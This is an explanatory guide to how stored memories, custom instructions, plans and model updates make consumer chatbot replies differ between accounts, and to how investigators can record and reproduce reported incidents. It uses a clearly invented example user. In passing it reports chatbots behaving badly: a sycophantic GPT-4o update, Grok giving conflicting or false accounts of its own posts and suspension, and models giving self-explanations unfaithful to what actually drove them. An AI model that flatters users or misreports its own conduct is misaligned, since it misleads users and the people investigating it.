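# Hidden per-user state in consumer chatbots and the reproduction of incidents

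## Why the same message can get different answers

Consumer chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are apps that pass a user's message to a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Two people who type the same words into the same chatbot often get different replies, partly by chance and partly because their accounts differ in what the company has stored about them, the settings they have chosen and the version of the product they have received. This becomes a problem when someone has to explain an incident, meaning a specific reported output or behaviour of a deployed chatbot. The usual first step is to try to reproduce the incident, that is, to get the same kind of behaviour again under stated conditions, but this can fail even when the report was true.

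In an invented case, a user named Dana asks a chatbot, "Should I tell my manager I'm overworked?" It replies, "No. Resign today and don't give notice." She posts a screenshot and it spreads. Fifty people paste the question into their own accounts, and all fifty get the expected advice to pick a good moment and bring examples. By evening, half the commenters think Dana faked the screenshot and the other half think the company has quietly fixed the fault, but neither group has enough evidence to tell.

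### From the send button to the reply

The model inside a chatbot keeps nothing between requests. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), a paper on a teaching game about AI, explains that the app stores the dialogue and resends the relevant parts with every new message. The app must therefore also send the model any stored information about a user with each request.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, an audit of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, break the route of a request into nine layers. Simplified to six steps, with the differences between users marked, the route looks like this:

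| Step | What the service does | What can differ between users |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the account | Reads the login, the device and the approximate location | Plan, region, account restrictions, and cohort (a group of accounts that the provider has assigned to one version of the product) |
| Pick a model and settings | Follows the user's menu choice, or leaves it to a router (software that decides which model, or which model setting, answers a message) | The models on offer, the amount of reasoning, the server |
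| Assemble the text | Joins the provider's instructions, the user's stored material, the earlier turns and the new message | Potentially everything except the new message |
| Generate | Runs the model, which writes the reply piece by piece and may call tools such as web search | The random draws, the load on the server, the search results |
| Filter | Checks the reply against the provider's rules and may block it | Any rules that depend on region or account restrictions |
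| Display | Formats the reply on the screen | The app, its version, the device |

Most of what is specific to the user is added in the third step. The service supplies a system prompt, which is a set of instructions from the provider that the model reads before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. If Dana has picked a personality preset, a style from a menu, the service adds the provider's wording for that style. It also adds her custom instructions, text she has written to be included in every conversation. It may add saved memories, a list of separate facts about her, and chat-history memory, which is information from her past conversations without a list of entries she can fully inspect. The service then adds the earlier turns of the current chat and her new message. The new message may be a small part of what the model reads.

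Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You*, a security researcher's post from spring 2025, gives an idea of how much text about a user ChatGPT can receive. The researcher got ChatGPT to print the text it had received about his account. It included dated memories, 15 notes on how he seemed to like his answers, 8 summaries of old topics, and the messages he had typed in about 40 recent chats. Another section listed details such as his plan, country, local hour, account age and use of dark mode. On a second account with little history, the section on the user's background said only "Nothing yet." A model can invent parts of such a printout, and this one mentioned three "memory-wipe events" that never happened. OpenAI has since changed its memory features, but the printout is still broadly consistent with OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, which lists past chats, saved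 memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources of personalization.

A user's subscription plan can also affect which features shape the answer. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.5 Instant to all ChatGPT users in May 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers on the web got the enhanced personalization first, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). For a while, a free user and a paying user could both correctly report using the same model even though their systems differed.

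### Five explanations for a failed reproduction

Chance is the explanation people most often underrate. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities, and the software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. That token joins the text and the process starts again for the next one. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial for non-specialists, give the standard formula for the probability of token $i$:

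$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the token's score and $T$, the temperature, sets how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. In the paper's toy example, a customer-service bot has four possible next moves, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$ it looks up the order 63.7% of the time, escalates the case 20.2%, asks a clarifying question 14.2% and denies the request 1.9%. So a bot that is working normally denies about one in fifty customers who send it the same input. The denial rate rises to 7.9% at $T = 2$ and falls to 0.1% at $T = 0.5$.

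Suppose Dana's resignation advice turns up in 2% of replies, no matter who asks. Each stranger who tries once has a 98% chance of missing it, so the chance that all fifty miss it is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. Fifty failures would therefore not be surprising even if the behaviour is real. It would take 149 single tries to bring the chance that they all miss it below 5%.

If one account in fifty carries a setting that produces the advice every time, and the fifty strangers are a random selection of users, the chance that none of them gets the advice is also 36%. Repeating the message on Dana's own account can distinguish this case from pure chance. Pure chance would bring the reply back about once in fifty tries, while a fixed setting would bring it back nearly always. Real cases can also lie in between, with a setting that raises the rate from, say, 2% to 20%.

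A tester cannot remove this variation entirely. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why replies vary even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Servers process many users' requests in batches. The size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding and can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores. A single different token can change the rest of a conversation. In a game of twenty questions in *Demystifying the oracle*, Gemini 2.5 Flash first answered "Yes" when asked whether its object was relatively small. On a rerun with an identical history, it answered "No", and the game took a different course.

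The company may also have changed the product for everyone between Dana's chat and the strangers' attempts. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and on April 28 it began to withdraw the update, according to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Someone who read about a strange answer from that weekend and tested it a week later was testing an earlier version of the model. OpenAI announced that withdrawal, but other changes come without notice. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues tested the same OpenAI model two months apart through the API (the access route for programmers) and found that its handling of users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas had completely reversed. Such changes are especially likely after a viral incident, because publicity gives a company a reason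 to act quickly. Repeating the question on Dana's account doesn't solve the problem, because her account has received the change too.

Earlier turns of the conversation can also change the answer. A screenshot usually shows only the last exchange, but the model may have received everything before it. Dana may have spent twenty messages complaining about her job, or asked the chatbot to play a reckless friend, while the fifty strangers all opened a new chat. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each and graded every reply. In the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated user to outside help about equally often overall, but at different points in the conversation. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn. A test that stops at the first reply would miss this pattern. Dana can read and copy her earlier turns so that other people can replay them, but she can't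 do this with most of what the service holds about her account.

Per-user state is anything a provider stores about, or assigns to, an account, device or session that changes the chatbot's answer to the same message. Examples include a custom instruction to be blunt, a memory that Dana has another job offer, and assignment to a test group with a less cautious system prompt. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste the same prompts into their own accounts, and repeatedly sent those prompts to the same models through the API without personal data. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the API replies and 35% of the users' replies, while Patagonia appeared in 91% and 37%. The API runs already included random sampling, so sampling noise is a poor explanation for the greater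 variation among users' replies. However, the study does not attribute the whole difference to the accounts, because the chat apps also use a system prompt and other components that the API runs lacked.

Accounts without a personal history look much more alike. In the 2026 interface audit, Wang and colleagues ran 200 questions from a social bias test on three accounts per provider, all on the same plan, and found no statistically reliable difference in accuracy. The Claude and Gemini accounts stayed within 1.2 percentage points of each other. One ChatGPT account scored 90.7%, while the other two scored 93.9% and 93.8%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). These results are evidence against large hidden differences between fresh accounts on the same plan, at least for multiple-choice accuracy. A rare outburst like the one Dana got would barely change such a score.

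The fifth explanation is fabrication. On June 18, 2024, a post on X appeared to expose a Russian troll account through a stray error message from GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) reports that the message did not come from the company's models and that someone had apparently written it by hand, because its code was invalid and the model's name was wrong. Those errors are much stronger evidence of forgery than a failure to reproduce the message. Google's *AI Overviews*, a company post from May 2024, responded to a wave of odd answers in the AI summaries above Google's search results. Google said that a very large number of the screenshots were fake, including some about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and encouraged people to run the searches themselves. It also acknowledged that other odd answers were real and said it had made more than a dozen technical changes. A reader who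 ran a search and saw nothing strange could not tell whether the screenshot was fake or Google had fixed the problem.

Some disputed screenshots are genuine but misleading. In December 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said that pictures appearing to show advertisements in the app were "either not real or not ads", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Nick Turley denies ChatGPT ad tests* (2025). "Not ads" covers genuine screenshots that people had misread, but the public had only OpenAI's word for either claim. A user can also stage an incident with real output by cropping out the instruction that asked for it.

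### What outsiders cannot see

If a model's weights are public, a tester can keep the exact version, record the whole input, fix the random seed and often get the same reply again. Testers can't do this with a commercial chatbot because they see only the message and the reply, not the full text sent to the model or the model's exact version.

Companies disclose only some of the hidden context behind a reply. Anthropic's *System prompts* contains one version of Claude's core system prompt, which applies to some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search on, use unpublished versions. ChatGPT can list the memories or files that contributed to a reply, but OpenAI warns that "Sources may not show every factor that shaped a response". The list is also left out when a user shares a conversation by link, so if Dana published a link to her chat instead of the screenshot,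 readers would see the conversation but not the memories that contributed to it.

Guessing the hidden text does not help much either. Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating system prompts to the start of their API requests. Repeated runs then agreed with each other 95.4% of the time, down from 97.2% without the prompts and close to the chat apps' 94.8%. But the average gap in accuracy between API and app only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points. A tester who sends Dana's question through the API, even with a leaked system prompt, is still not testing the product she used.

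### Confounds

A confound is a difference between two tests, other than the one under study, that could explain why their results differ. Suppose Dana's friend Tomas suspects that her saved memories caused the incident. Three days after it, he pastes the question into a new chat on his own account, which has memory off, gets sensible advice, and concludes that memory was to blame. But the company may have updated the model in those three days, Dana may have been twelve angry messages into a conversation, and she may pay for a plan that he doesn't have. Each of these is a confound. Dana and Tomas also saw only one reply each, and replies can differ by chance even under identical conditions. If Dana turned off memory on her own account and asked again in a new chat, the plan would be the same, but she would have removed the angry messages along with the memories, so she still couldn't tell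 which of the two had mattered.

The blog post *An AI Odyssey, Part 2* (2026) describes two colleagues who asked ChatGPT "essentially" the same question, whether a programmer can make OpenAI's models do more reasoning through the API. ChatGPT told one that it was impossible and the other that it was possible with a particular interface, the Responses API. The possible causes the post mentions include differences in wording, custom instructions and conversation history. Because several of these may have differed at once and each account produced only one answer, the two replies are not enough to determine which difference was responsible, or whether any was.

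## Recording an incident before the account changes

To explain the reply Dana received, an investigator needs a record of her account as it was when she sent the question. The account can start to change the same day, and some of the changes happen without any action by her. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes a background process that rewrites ChatGPT's memory over time. In its example, a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later says that the user went there. Dana can also destroy evidence by deleting the chat, switching memory off or arguing with the chatbot, so the investigator should first ask her to leave the account alone until she has copied what it holds.

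### What to ask for on the first day

The list starts with the items that can change without anyone touching them.

1. The memory summary, the saved memories and the Sources list that may appear below the reply. Dana should open every entry and take a screenshot, without pressing the nearby buttons that correct or delete it. OpenAI introduced Sources alongside GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*, so older incidents have no such list.
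2. The full conversation from its first message, with attachments and any message she edited and sent again. She should also note whether the chat belonged to a project, because project instructions override a user's general custom instructions, as OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains. If she deletes the chat, a later export won't bring it back.
3. The time she sent the message, with the time zone. The time of her public post is no substitute. With an update as short-lived as the sycophantic GPT-4o one, an error of a day or two can attach an incident to the wrong version of a model.
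4. The model name on the screen, the app or browser, its version and the device. Apps often update themselves overnight. Dana should copy the label and not ask the model what it is: in the forum thread *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a user got conflicting information this way and couldn't tell whether the label or the answer was wrong.
5. Her plan, region and language, and whether the account belongs to an employer. She may upgrade or travel before anyone runs a test. OpenAI also assigns accounts an age category, which can change.
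6. Custom instructions, personality preset, other style settings such as warmth and emoji use, and connected apps. People tend to edit these after an alarming reply, so Dana should list what she changed in the preceding weeks and what she has changed since. A connected mailbox changes with every new email.
7. A data export. It may take days to arrive, so she should request it at once.

The memory pages don't show everything. OpenAI calls the summary a high-level view and warns that it can omit details, including some from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Dana can ask the chatbot for more with the prompt in Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, which is meant for people switching from another chatbot and requests every stored entry word for word with the date it was saved. The reply may still include invented entries, as the Embrace The Red printout did.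 On ChatGPT she can ask in a temporary chat with personalization on, which can read existing memories but does not create or update any.

### Screenshots, shared links, exports and logs

A screenshot is weak evidence that an exchange took place, since anyone can fake or crop one. It is much more useful for recording the settings pages, the Sources list and the model label, because other forms of evidence often omit them. A continuous screen recording that starts in the settings and scrolls through the whole chat makes cropping harder.

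A shared link is better evidence of the exchange because the provider hosts the page, and a user cannot simply retype the reply. Readers should check that the address belongs to the provider. But OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a link can cover a single response instead of the full conversation, so a user can still leave out context. On a personal account, the page is a snapshot that leaves out later messages unless the user updates it, and it disappears if she deletes the chat or her account. An investigator should therefore save a dated copy. The page also omits the Sources list, so it can show that the exchange happened without showing why the chatbot replied as it did.

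Companies differ in what else their shared pages show. For *ShareChat* (2025), Yan, Nguyen and colleagues collected 142,808 publicly shared conversations from five services. They could extract a model version from ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini pages but not from Claude pages, and the time of each turn only from ChatGPT and Grok pages. Their collection ended in October 2025, and the pages may have changed since.

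A data export usually contains much more. The waiting times below come from OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, Anthropic's *Export your Claude data* and Google's *Download your Gemini Apps data*. These pages do not list every field, so the last three rows rely on other people's documentation of the files, mainly three guides from Portable AI Memory, a project for moving data between chatbots: *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, *Anthropic / Claude* and *Google / Gemini*. The first two of those guides describe exports as of February 2026.

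| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to request it | Data controls in settings, or the Privacy Portal | Privacy settings, on the web or desktop app only | Google Takeout: "My Activity", then "Gemini Apps" |
| Wait | Up to 7 days | Usually a small delay | A few hours to a few days |
| Life of the download link | 24 hours for a settings export | 24 hours | 7 days |
| Conversations | Messages with times, including edited branches | Messages with times, some reasoning text and tool use | Single exchanges with times, which the reader must regroup into chats |
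| Model used | For each message, where present | No field listed | No field listed |
| Memory | Saved-memory updates inside the chats where they occurred | A separate memory file | None listed |

Gemini users can easily download the wrong thing, because the Takeout box labelled "Gemini" covers only Gems, Google's customized assistants.

Even the ChatGPT model record has gaps. difegam's *Data Models*, the documentation for a program that converts ChatGPT exports, notes that the model field for a whole conversation can read "auto" or be empty, so an investigator should check the field on the individual reply. It also lists custom instructions among the contents of a conversation, which may preserve their wording after Dana has edited her settings. According to difegam's *ChatGPT Export Format*, a settings file separately records the last model used on the web and in the iPhone app, but because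 it describes recent use, it is poor evidence about an older incident.

An export can also help date a saved memory. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used exports from 80 ChatGPT users to recover 2,050 memory entries, each with the user message that came just before it. Dana could use the same method to check whether an entry existed before her incident. It probably wouldn't recover the newer memory summary, which the service composes in the background and not in a particular chat.

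An export is a set of ordinary files on the user's computer, so the user could alter it before passing it on. A shared link can serve as a check, because ChatGPT's export lists the identifiers of shared links and of the conversations they came from. If the link and the export contain the same text, forgery is much less likely. An unaltered export can also contain errors. Scott Logic's *Extracting Data from AI Models* (2025) reports conversations with missing or malformed timestamps. ChatGPT Business and Enterprise accounts have no self-service export, and their shared links open only for members of the same workspace.

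The provider's logs may be the best evidence. Google (2026) says the data it collects from Gemini use includes model thinking steps, device information and data from connected apps. Companies can also search across users. In a pilot for outside researchers, Anthropic analysed about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations for Stanford and as many for Oxford. A company could use a search that large to estimate how often a reply like Dana's occurs, but outsiders learn only what it chooses to publish. Dana should send the provider the time and the conversation's identifier early, since OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for only 30 days. Even a complete log would show only what the model received, not which part of it affected the reply. To find that out, someone has to change the input and run the model again.

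### Asking the chatbot why

People often ask a chatbot to explain an answer, and it usually gives a reason. The model produces that reason in a new computation that starts from the answer already given. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation draws on whatever caused the original answer. In a consumer app, the text the model reads may not mention the router's choice or Dana's cohort, and by the time she asks, a different model may be answering with a different version of her memory.

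A chatbot's own account of an incident can be badly wrong. After X briefly suspended xAI's chatbot Grok in August 2025, Grok gave three conflicting accounts of the suspension, according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Can't Control His AI* (2025). In a CNN story carried by KEYT, Grok denied making any threat when asked about its own threatening posts. In 2024, ChatGPT told a user that it had messaged him first, but OpenAI explained that a message had arrived blank, according to Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT is doing something strange, and it could change AI chatbots forever* (2024).

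A model's explanation is no more trustworthy when it is self-critical. For *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers asked six leading models which answer a teenager had written, then revealed the truth and asked for explanations. One model mentioned stereotyping in its explanations in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other, yet stereotypes influenced its judgments the most.

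*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), however, found that explanations from every model tested helped a second model predict what the first would do in related cases. Explanations from the best-performing models corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But some explanations were highly misleading, including one for a traffic dilemma where swapping the pedestrians' genders led the model to act against its stated reasoning. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models identify the evidence behind their decisions more accurately, and that some prompts make explanations more convincing without making them more faithful.

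The chatbot's explanation is useful as a lead. If the chatbot tells Dana that it considered her job offer, she can look for the offer in her saved memories, and a tester can later remove it and repeat the question. If the offer isn't there, the chatbot may have invented it or drawn it from chat-history memory that she can't inspect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against relying on a single run, because explanations also vary between runs. Dana should ask several times, but only after she has saved everything else, since each question adds to the conversation.

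### Consent and redaction

Dana may not know what she is handing over. Dash and colleagues detected no user request for 96% of the memories they examined. They found personal data, as European law defines it, in 28% of all entries, and health information in the memories of 35% of participants. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar share of unrequested entries among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They also found that memory could record a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis. Dana should read the material before she agrees to share it, and check for information about other people, such as her manager.

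The study *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) is a usable model for consent. Before exporting anything, participants read about the purpose, the data requested, the main privacy risk and their right to withdraw. They also read that the researchers could not delete a donated history later, because they kept no link between the person and the data. An incident investigator knows who Dana is, so the agreement should state who will see her memory, what they may publish and when they will delete it. The investigator should also request less data, because a full ChatGPT export includes her email address and often her phone number and birth year. One conversation and the settings pages are usually enough, and Dana can extract them on her own computer.

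Redaction should also start on her device. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a script on each participant's computer removed names, email addresses and similar details before the upload. Zaman and Hoque describe a further step in which software replaced names and places with generic labels. This works well for a study of what people talk about, but in a reproduction the redacted text is a new input and may not produce the same reply. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming* post, a user asks what to buy for flash photography underwater. ChatGPT without memory gave a generic checklist, while ChatGPT with memory used the person's exact camera and lights to recommend a particular trigger. Redacting the equipment would have removed the cause of the difference.

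Replacing a detail with another of the same kind, such as a different employer's name or a city of similar size, usually interferes less with reproducing the incident than deleting it. The record should mark each replacement. Dana still has the original, so she can run both versions several times on a spare account and report only how often each produced the advice. If the advice appears only with the original, the hidden detail may be part of the cause, and outsiders will know that their failures to reproduce the advice with the redacted version are weak evidence against her report.

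### A record form

Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) called for a standardized report for flaws in AI systems. The smaller form below is for incidents in which per-user state may matter. It is filled in for Dana with invented details. The third column separates what someone has checked from what Dana remembers. "None" means someone looked and found nothing, so an investigator should never use it for a question nobody asked.

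| Item | Entry | How known |
|---|---|---|
| Message | "Should I tell my manager I'm overworked?" | Shared link and export |
| Reply | "No. Resign today and don't give notice." | Shared link and export |
| Time sent | November 10, 2026, 21:42 (UTC−5) | Export |
| Earlier turns | 12 messages about her workload, increasingly angry; no request for role-play | Export |
| Edits, attachments, project | None | Export and screen recording |
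| Model | "Auto" on screen; export names a model for this reply | Screenshot and export |
| Plan, region, language | Paid personal plan; Ohio, US; English | Settings page; region from Dana |
| App and device | iPhone app, version 4.18; updated itself on November 12 | Phone settings |
| Custom instructions | "Be blunt. Skip the disclaimers." Unchanged since August | Screenshot; date from Dana |
| Preset and style settings | Default | Screenshot |
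| Memory summary | Describes her as tired of her job | Screenshot, November 11, 08:30 |
| Saved memories | 23 entries, including a job offer from "Company A" | Screenshot; export dates the offer to October 29 |
| Sources list | The job offer only; custom instructions not listed | Screenshot; may be incomplete |
| Connected apps | Calendar | Screenshot |
| Recent changes | Turned on chat-history memory on November 2; none since the incident | Dana |
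| Cohort, router decision, system prompt | Not visible to the user | Asked the provider on November 11; no answer yet |
| Chatbot's explanation | Asked three times: job offer twice, blunt style once | Lead only |
| Repeats | Dana's account: not yet tried. Other accounts: 50 single tries, no match | Public replies; settings unknown |
| Consent | Two named investigators may read everything and publish the redacted form; deletion by March 31, 2027 | Signed November 11 |
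| Redactions | Employer's and manager's names replaced; nothing deleted | Dana keeps the original |

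## Memory, custom instructions and personality settings

Dana's record lists several kinds of text that the service may have placed before her question: her custom instructions, a memory summary, 23 saved memories and anything the chatbot took from her calendar. She can read some of this in full, some in outline and some not at all. Settings pages can show facts that never reach the model and omit facts that do. An investigator therefore needs to know how each kind of text gets from the account to the model.

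### From a remark to a later reply

A remembered fact goes through four steps. The service writes an entry based on something the user said, stores it, selects it when a later message arrives, and places it in the text that the model reads. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a test of how memories distort answers, write the simplest version like this:

$$p = [\mathcal{M}_u \,\|\, q], \qquad y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

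Here $\mathcal{M}_u$ is the set of stored statements about user $u$, $q$ is the new message, and the double bar means joining the two texts. The model $f_\theta$ takes the combined text $p$ as input and draws a reply $y$ at random. Two people who paste the same $q$ have different $\mathcal{M}_u$, so the model receives a different $p$ for each of them. In this version, $p$ always includes every memory. If the service selects memories first, a subset replaces $\mathcal{M}_u$, and that subset can change from one message to the next.

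A memory system can also store an entry and fail to retrieve it. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MEMAUDIT*, had 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden facts, work through ordinary tasks with five research memory systems. They then tried to reconstruct the facts, first from everything a system had stored and then from only the five entries that its own search returned. On a scale from 0 to 1, the full store scored about 0.6 and the returned entries scored lower, so an entry on Dana's memory page doesn't prove that the model received it. The assistants completed nearly every task anyway, even one with no memory, so an answer that suits Dana doesn't prove that memory contributed.

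The service adds custom instructions to every conversation, without a selection step. Dana can read and copy hers, which makes them the easiest part of her account to test. They are also easy to forget. She wrote "Be blunt. Skip the disclaimers." in August and might not think of it when someone asks in November whether she has changed anything.

A user who picks a personality preset such as ChatGPT's "Nerdy" sees its name but normally not the provider's instructions behind it. The provider can reword those instructions without changing the name, so two users who report the same preset months apart may have had different instructions.

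A model can receive guidance on style even when the custom-instructions field is empty. The Embrace The Red researcher had set no custom instructions, yet his printout included an instruction to use notes on his preferences to improve responses. Each note he saw was labelled "Confidence=high". In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) reports obtaining a similar printout, which included a note that he asked for entertaining personas, such as a highly dramatic pelican and a walrus with a Russian accent. A user with notes like these could truthfully report default settings even though the model had been given a description of how that user likes to be answered.

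### ChatGPT's three memory designs

The saved memories feature dates from April 2024. During a conversation, the model can call a tool named "bio", which stores a short, dated statement such as "The user lives in Seattle". In the 2025 printout, the system prompt contained these statements as a numbered list. OpenAI says the design depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Dash and colleagues looked for such instructions by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", and found few. The search terms quoted in their paper are all English, and most of their participants lived in Europe, so they may have missed some requests in other languages.

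ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so deleting a chat doesn't erase the memories it produced, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. A user can therefore delete the evidence of where a memory came from without deleting the memory.

Chat-history memory launched in April 2025, when a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming began to write notes from past conversations without needing a cue. The Embrace The Red researcher had expected ChatGPT to search old chats on demand, but when he asked three times about one-off conversations from about a year earlier, it had no information about them. It had only the condensed notes and his recent messages, without its own replies. Under that design, a user's messages from an unusual experiment a week earlier could reach the model word for word, while a chat from the previous year could affect an answer only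 if the notes included something from it.

Willison noticed the feature when he uploaded a photograph of a dog and asked ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The result included a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", which he hadn't requested. When he asked why, ChatGPT mentioned the setting of the photograph and his having talked about being in Half Moon Bay. A chatbot's explanation needs checking, but the printout supported this one, since it listed him as living there. He also had to restart a test in which ChatGPT was guessing where a photograph was taken, because he realised that his location was already in its notes.

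In June 2026 OpenAI began releasing the third design, a summary that the background process keeps revising. Where the option exists, users can switch between this "improved memory" and the older list. Two people who both say memory was on may therefore have been using different systems. The change can also disrupt an account whose owner changed nothing. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user who had treated saved memories as a configuration file for the chatbot found the move to a summary very disruptive.

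ChatGPT searches a user's past chats, files and connected apps only when personal context is likely to improve the answer. It can also use a remembered detail to word a web search. Two users then get different search results, and a tester who compares only their answers could easily attribute the difference to the web rather than to memory.

A relevant memory doesn't always affect the reply. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* reports OpenAI's own test scores. Between 2025 and 2026, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and accuracy as circumstances change from 52.2% to 75.1%. At 82.8%, about one recall test in six still fails. If a memory caused Dana's reply, it might not recur every time, even on her own account.

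Some controls do less than their names suggest. "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to a fact less often but doesn't delete its source. Disconnecting an app stops new access, but past conversations that used its content remain. If a user turns memory off, their old chats stay in their history, and ChatGPT can build new memories from them when memory is turned back on. OpenAI says it may also use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, regardless of the memory and personalization settings. An account with every setting off can therefore still carry some state, which presumably matters most for incidents about topics like self-harm.

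ChatGPT's memory summary and Sources list leave out some details. Users also can't see the text the service selected for a particular message or any context it used for safety.

### Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Grok

Gemini can draw on more personal data than a user's chat history. Users can save facts and preferences themselves, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes. Gemini can also learn from past chats, a setting that was on by default when Google announced it in *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*. In January 2026 Google added Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search. Woodward (2026) says in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that these connections are off until the user turns them on.

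*Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that a Gemini 3 model can process about a million tokens at once, but a user's emails and photographs often exceed that by orders of magnitude. The model therefore searches the personal data, and the system condenses the results to fit, a technique Google calls context packing. Because the model chooses the searches, the packed context may differ between two runs of the same question. The user may see the word "Personalizing" during this process, Gemini tries to cite the sources it used, and Google now offers a viewable memory summary, but none of these shows everything the searches returned or left out. As a check, a user can have the app regenerate a reply without personalization.

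Claude's memory is on by default for personal accounts, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. In company accounts, administrators control whether it is available, and each user must turn it on. Memory covers things like the user's work, projects, the people around them and how they like to communicate. By default, it excludes sensitive subjects, including health, religion and politics. Users can turn on a setting to allow these, but The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports that the setting isn't retroactive and that some categories, such as criminal history and immigration status, remain excluded even when it is on. Two users could therefore tell Claude the same thing on the same day and end up with different memories.

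The August 2026 change that The Next Web describes also combined the memory of ordinary Claude chats with that of Cowork, Anthropic's tool for delegating office tasks. An odd reply in a chat may now come from work done in Cowork. Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory* explains that projects remain separate, so Claude can draw on different memories when the same question is asked inside a project and outside it. Users can view and edit what Claude has stored. A Syracuse University guide to an earlier version of the settings describes one switch for memory generated from chats and another for searches of past chats. Search results may not appear on the memory page, so an investigator should record both settings.

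Microsoft says Copilot users can update or delete particular memories and turn off personalization, according to Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing*. Users of both Copilot and Grok depend heavily on what the company chooses to display. An audit of commercial assistants gives some idea of how much Copilot leaves out, but no equivalent exists for Grok.

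### How much the memory page leaves out

Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, created two fictional people with 83 personal attributes, such as a birth date, an illness or a job history. They chose unusual values that a model was unlikely to guess. In June and July 2026 they mentioned these details in ordinary conversations on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion app Replika, without asking the chatbots to remember anything. They deleted the chats but kept the stored memory. Then they read the memory page, asked a general question about what the chatbot remembered, and asked about each attribute separately. The table shows how many attributes each method recovered on the four general assistants, calculated from the percentages in the paper.

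| Assistant | On the memory page | General question | Separate questions | Any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 33 | 26 | 59 | 67 |
| Copilot | 0 | 15 | 29 | 33 |
| Gemini | 0 | 14 | 25 | 28 |
| Claude | 21 | 5 | 21 | 26 |

On ChatGPT, the page showed about half of what the account could produce. On Copilot and Gemini it showed nothing, although both could answer questions about dozens of the attributes. Claude's page was much closer to complete, but the page and the separate questions each revealed some attributes that the other did not. For Dana, the general request "What do you remember about me?" is therefore a poor substitute for specific questions, and if the investigator suspects the job offer, somebody should ask about it directly.

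A specific question can also mislead. Copilot denied remembering a persona's birth date when Jarin and colleagues asked for it directly, then revealed it in answer to a different kind of prompt. A model can also confirm a memory that isn't in its store, an error that *OP-Bench* (2026) includes tests for. The investigator should therefore ask an open question that doesn't supply the answer, such as "What job offers have I mentioned?"

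Some of the attributes missing from the page may not have come from a permanent hidden store, because information derived from deleted chats can take time to disappear. Jarin and colleagues deleted both the chats and the stored memory, then waited 48 hours before testing, while OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete what it has learned from chat history after a user turns that feature off. But the model could still use the information on the day of the test, which is what matters for an incident. Direct questions about the attributes still succeeded 26.7% of the time on ChatGPT and 23.8% on Copilot, compared with 0.6% on Claude and none on Gemini.

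The audit was limited to two personas and free accounts, and Anthropic changed Claude's memory in August, just after the tests. Grok's memory is also on by default, but the researchers dropped Grok because its bot detection blocked their automated sessions.

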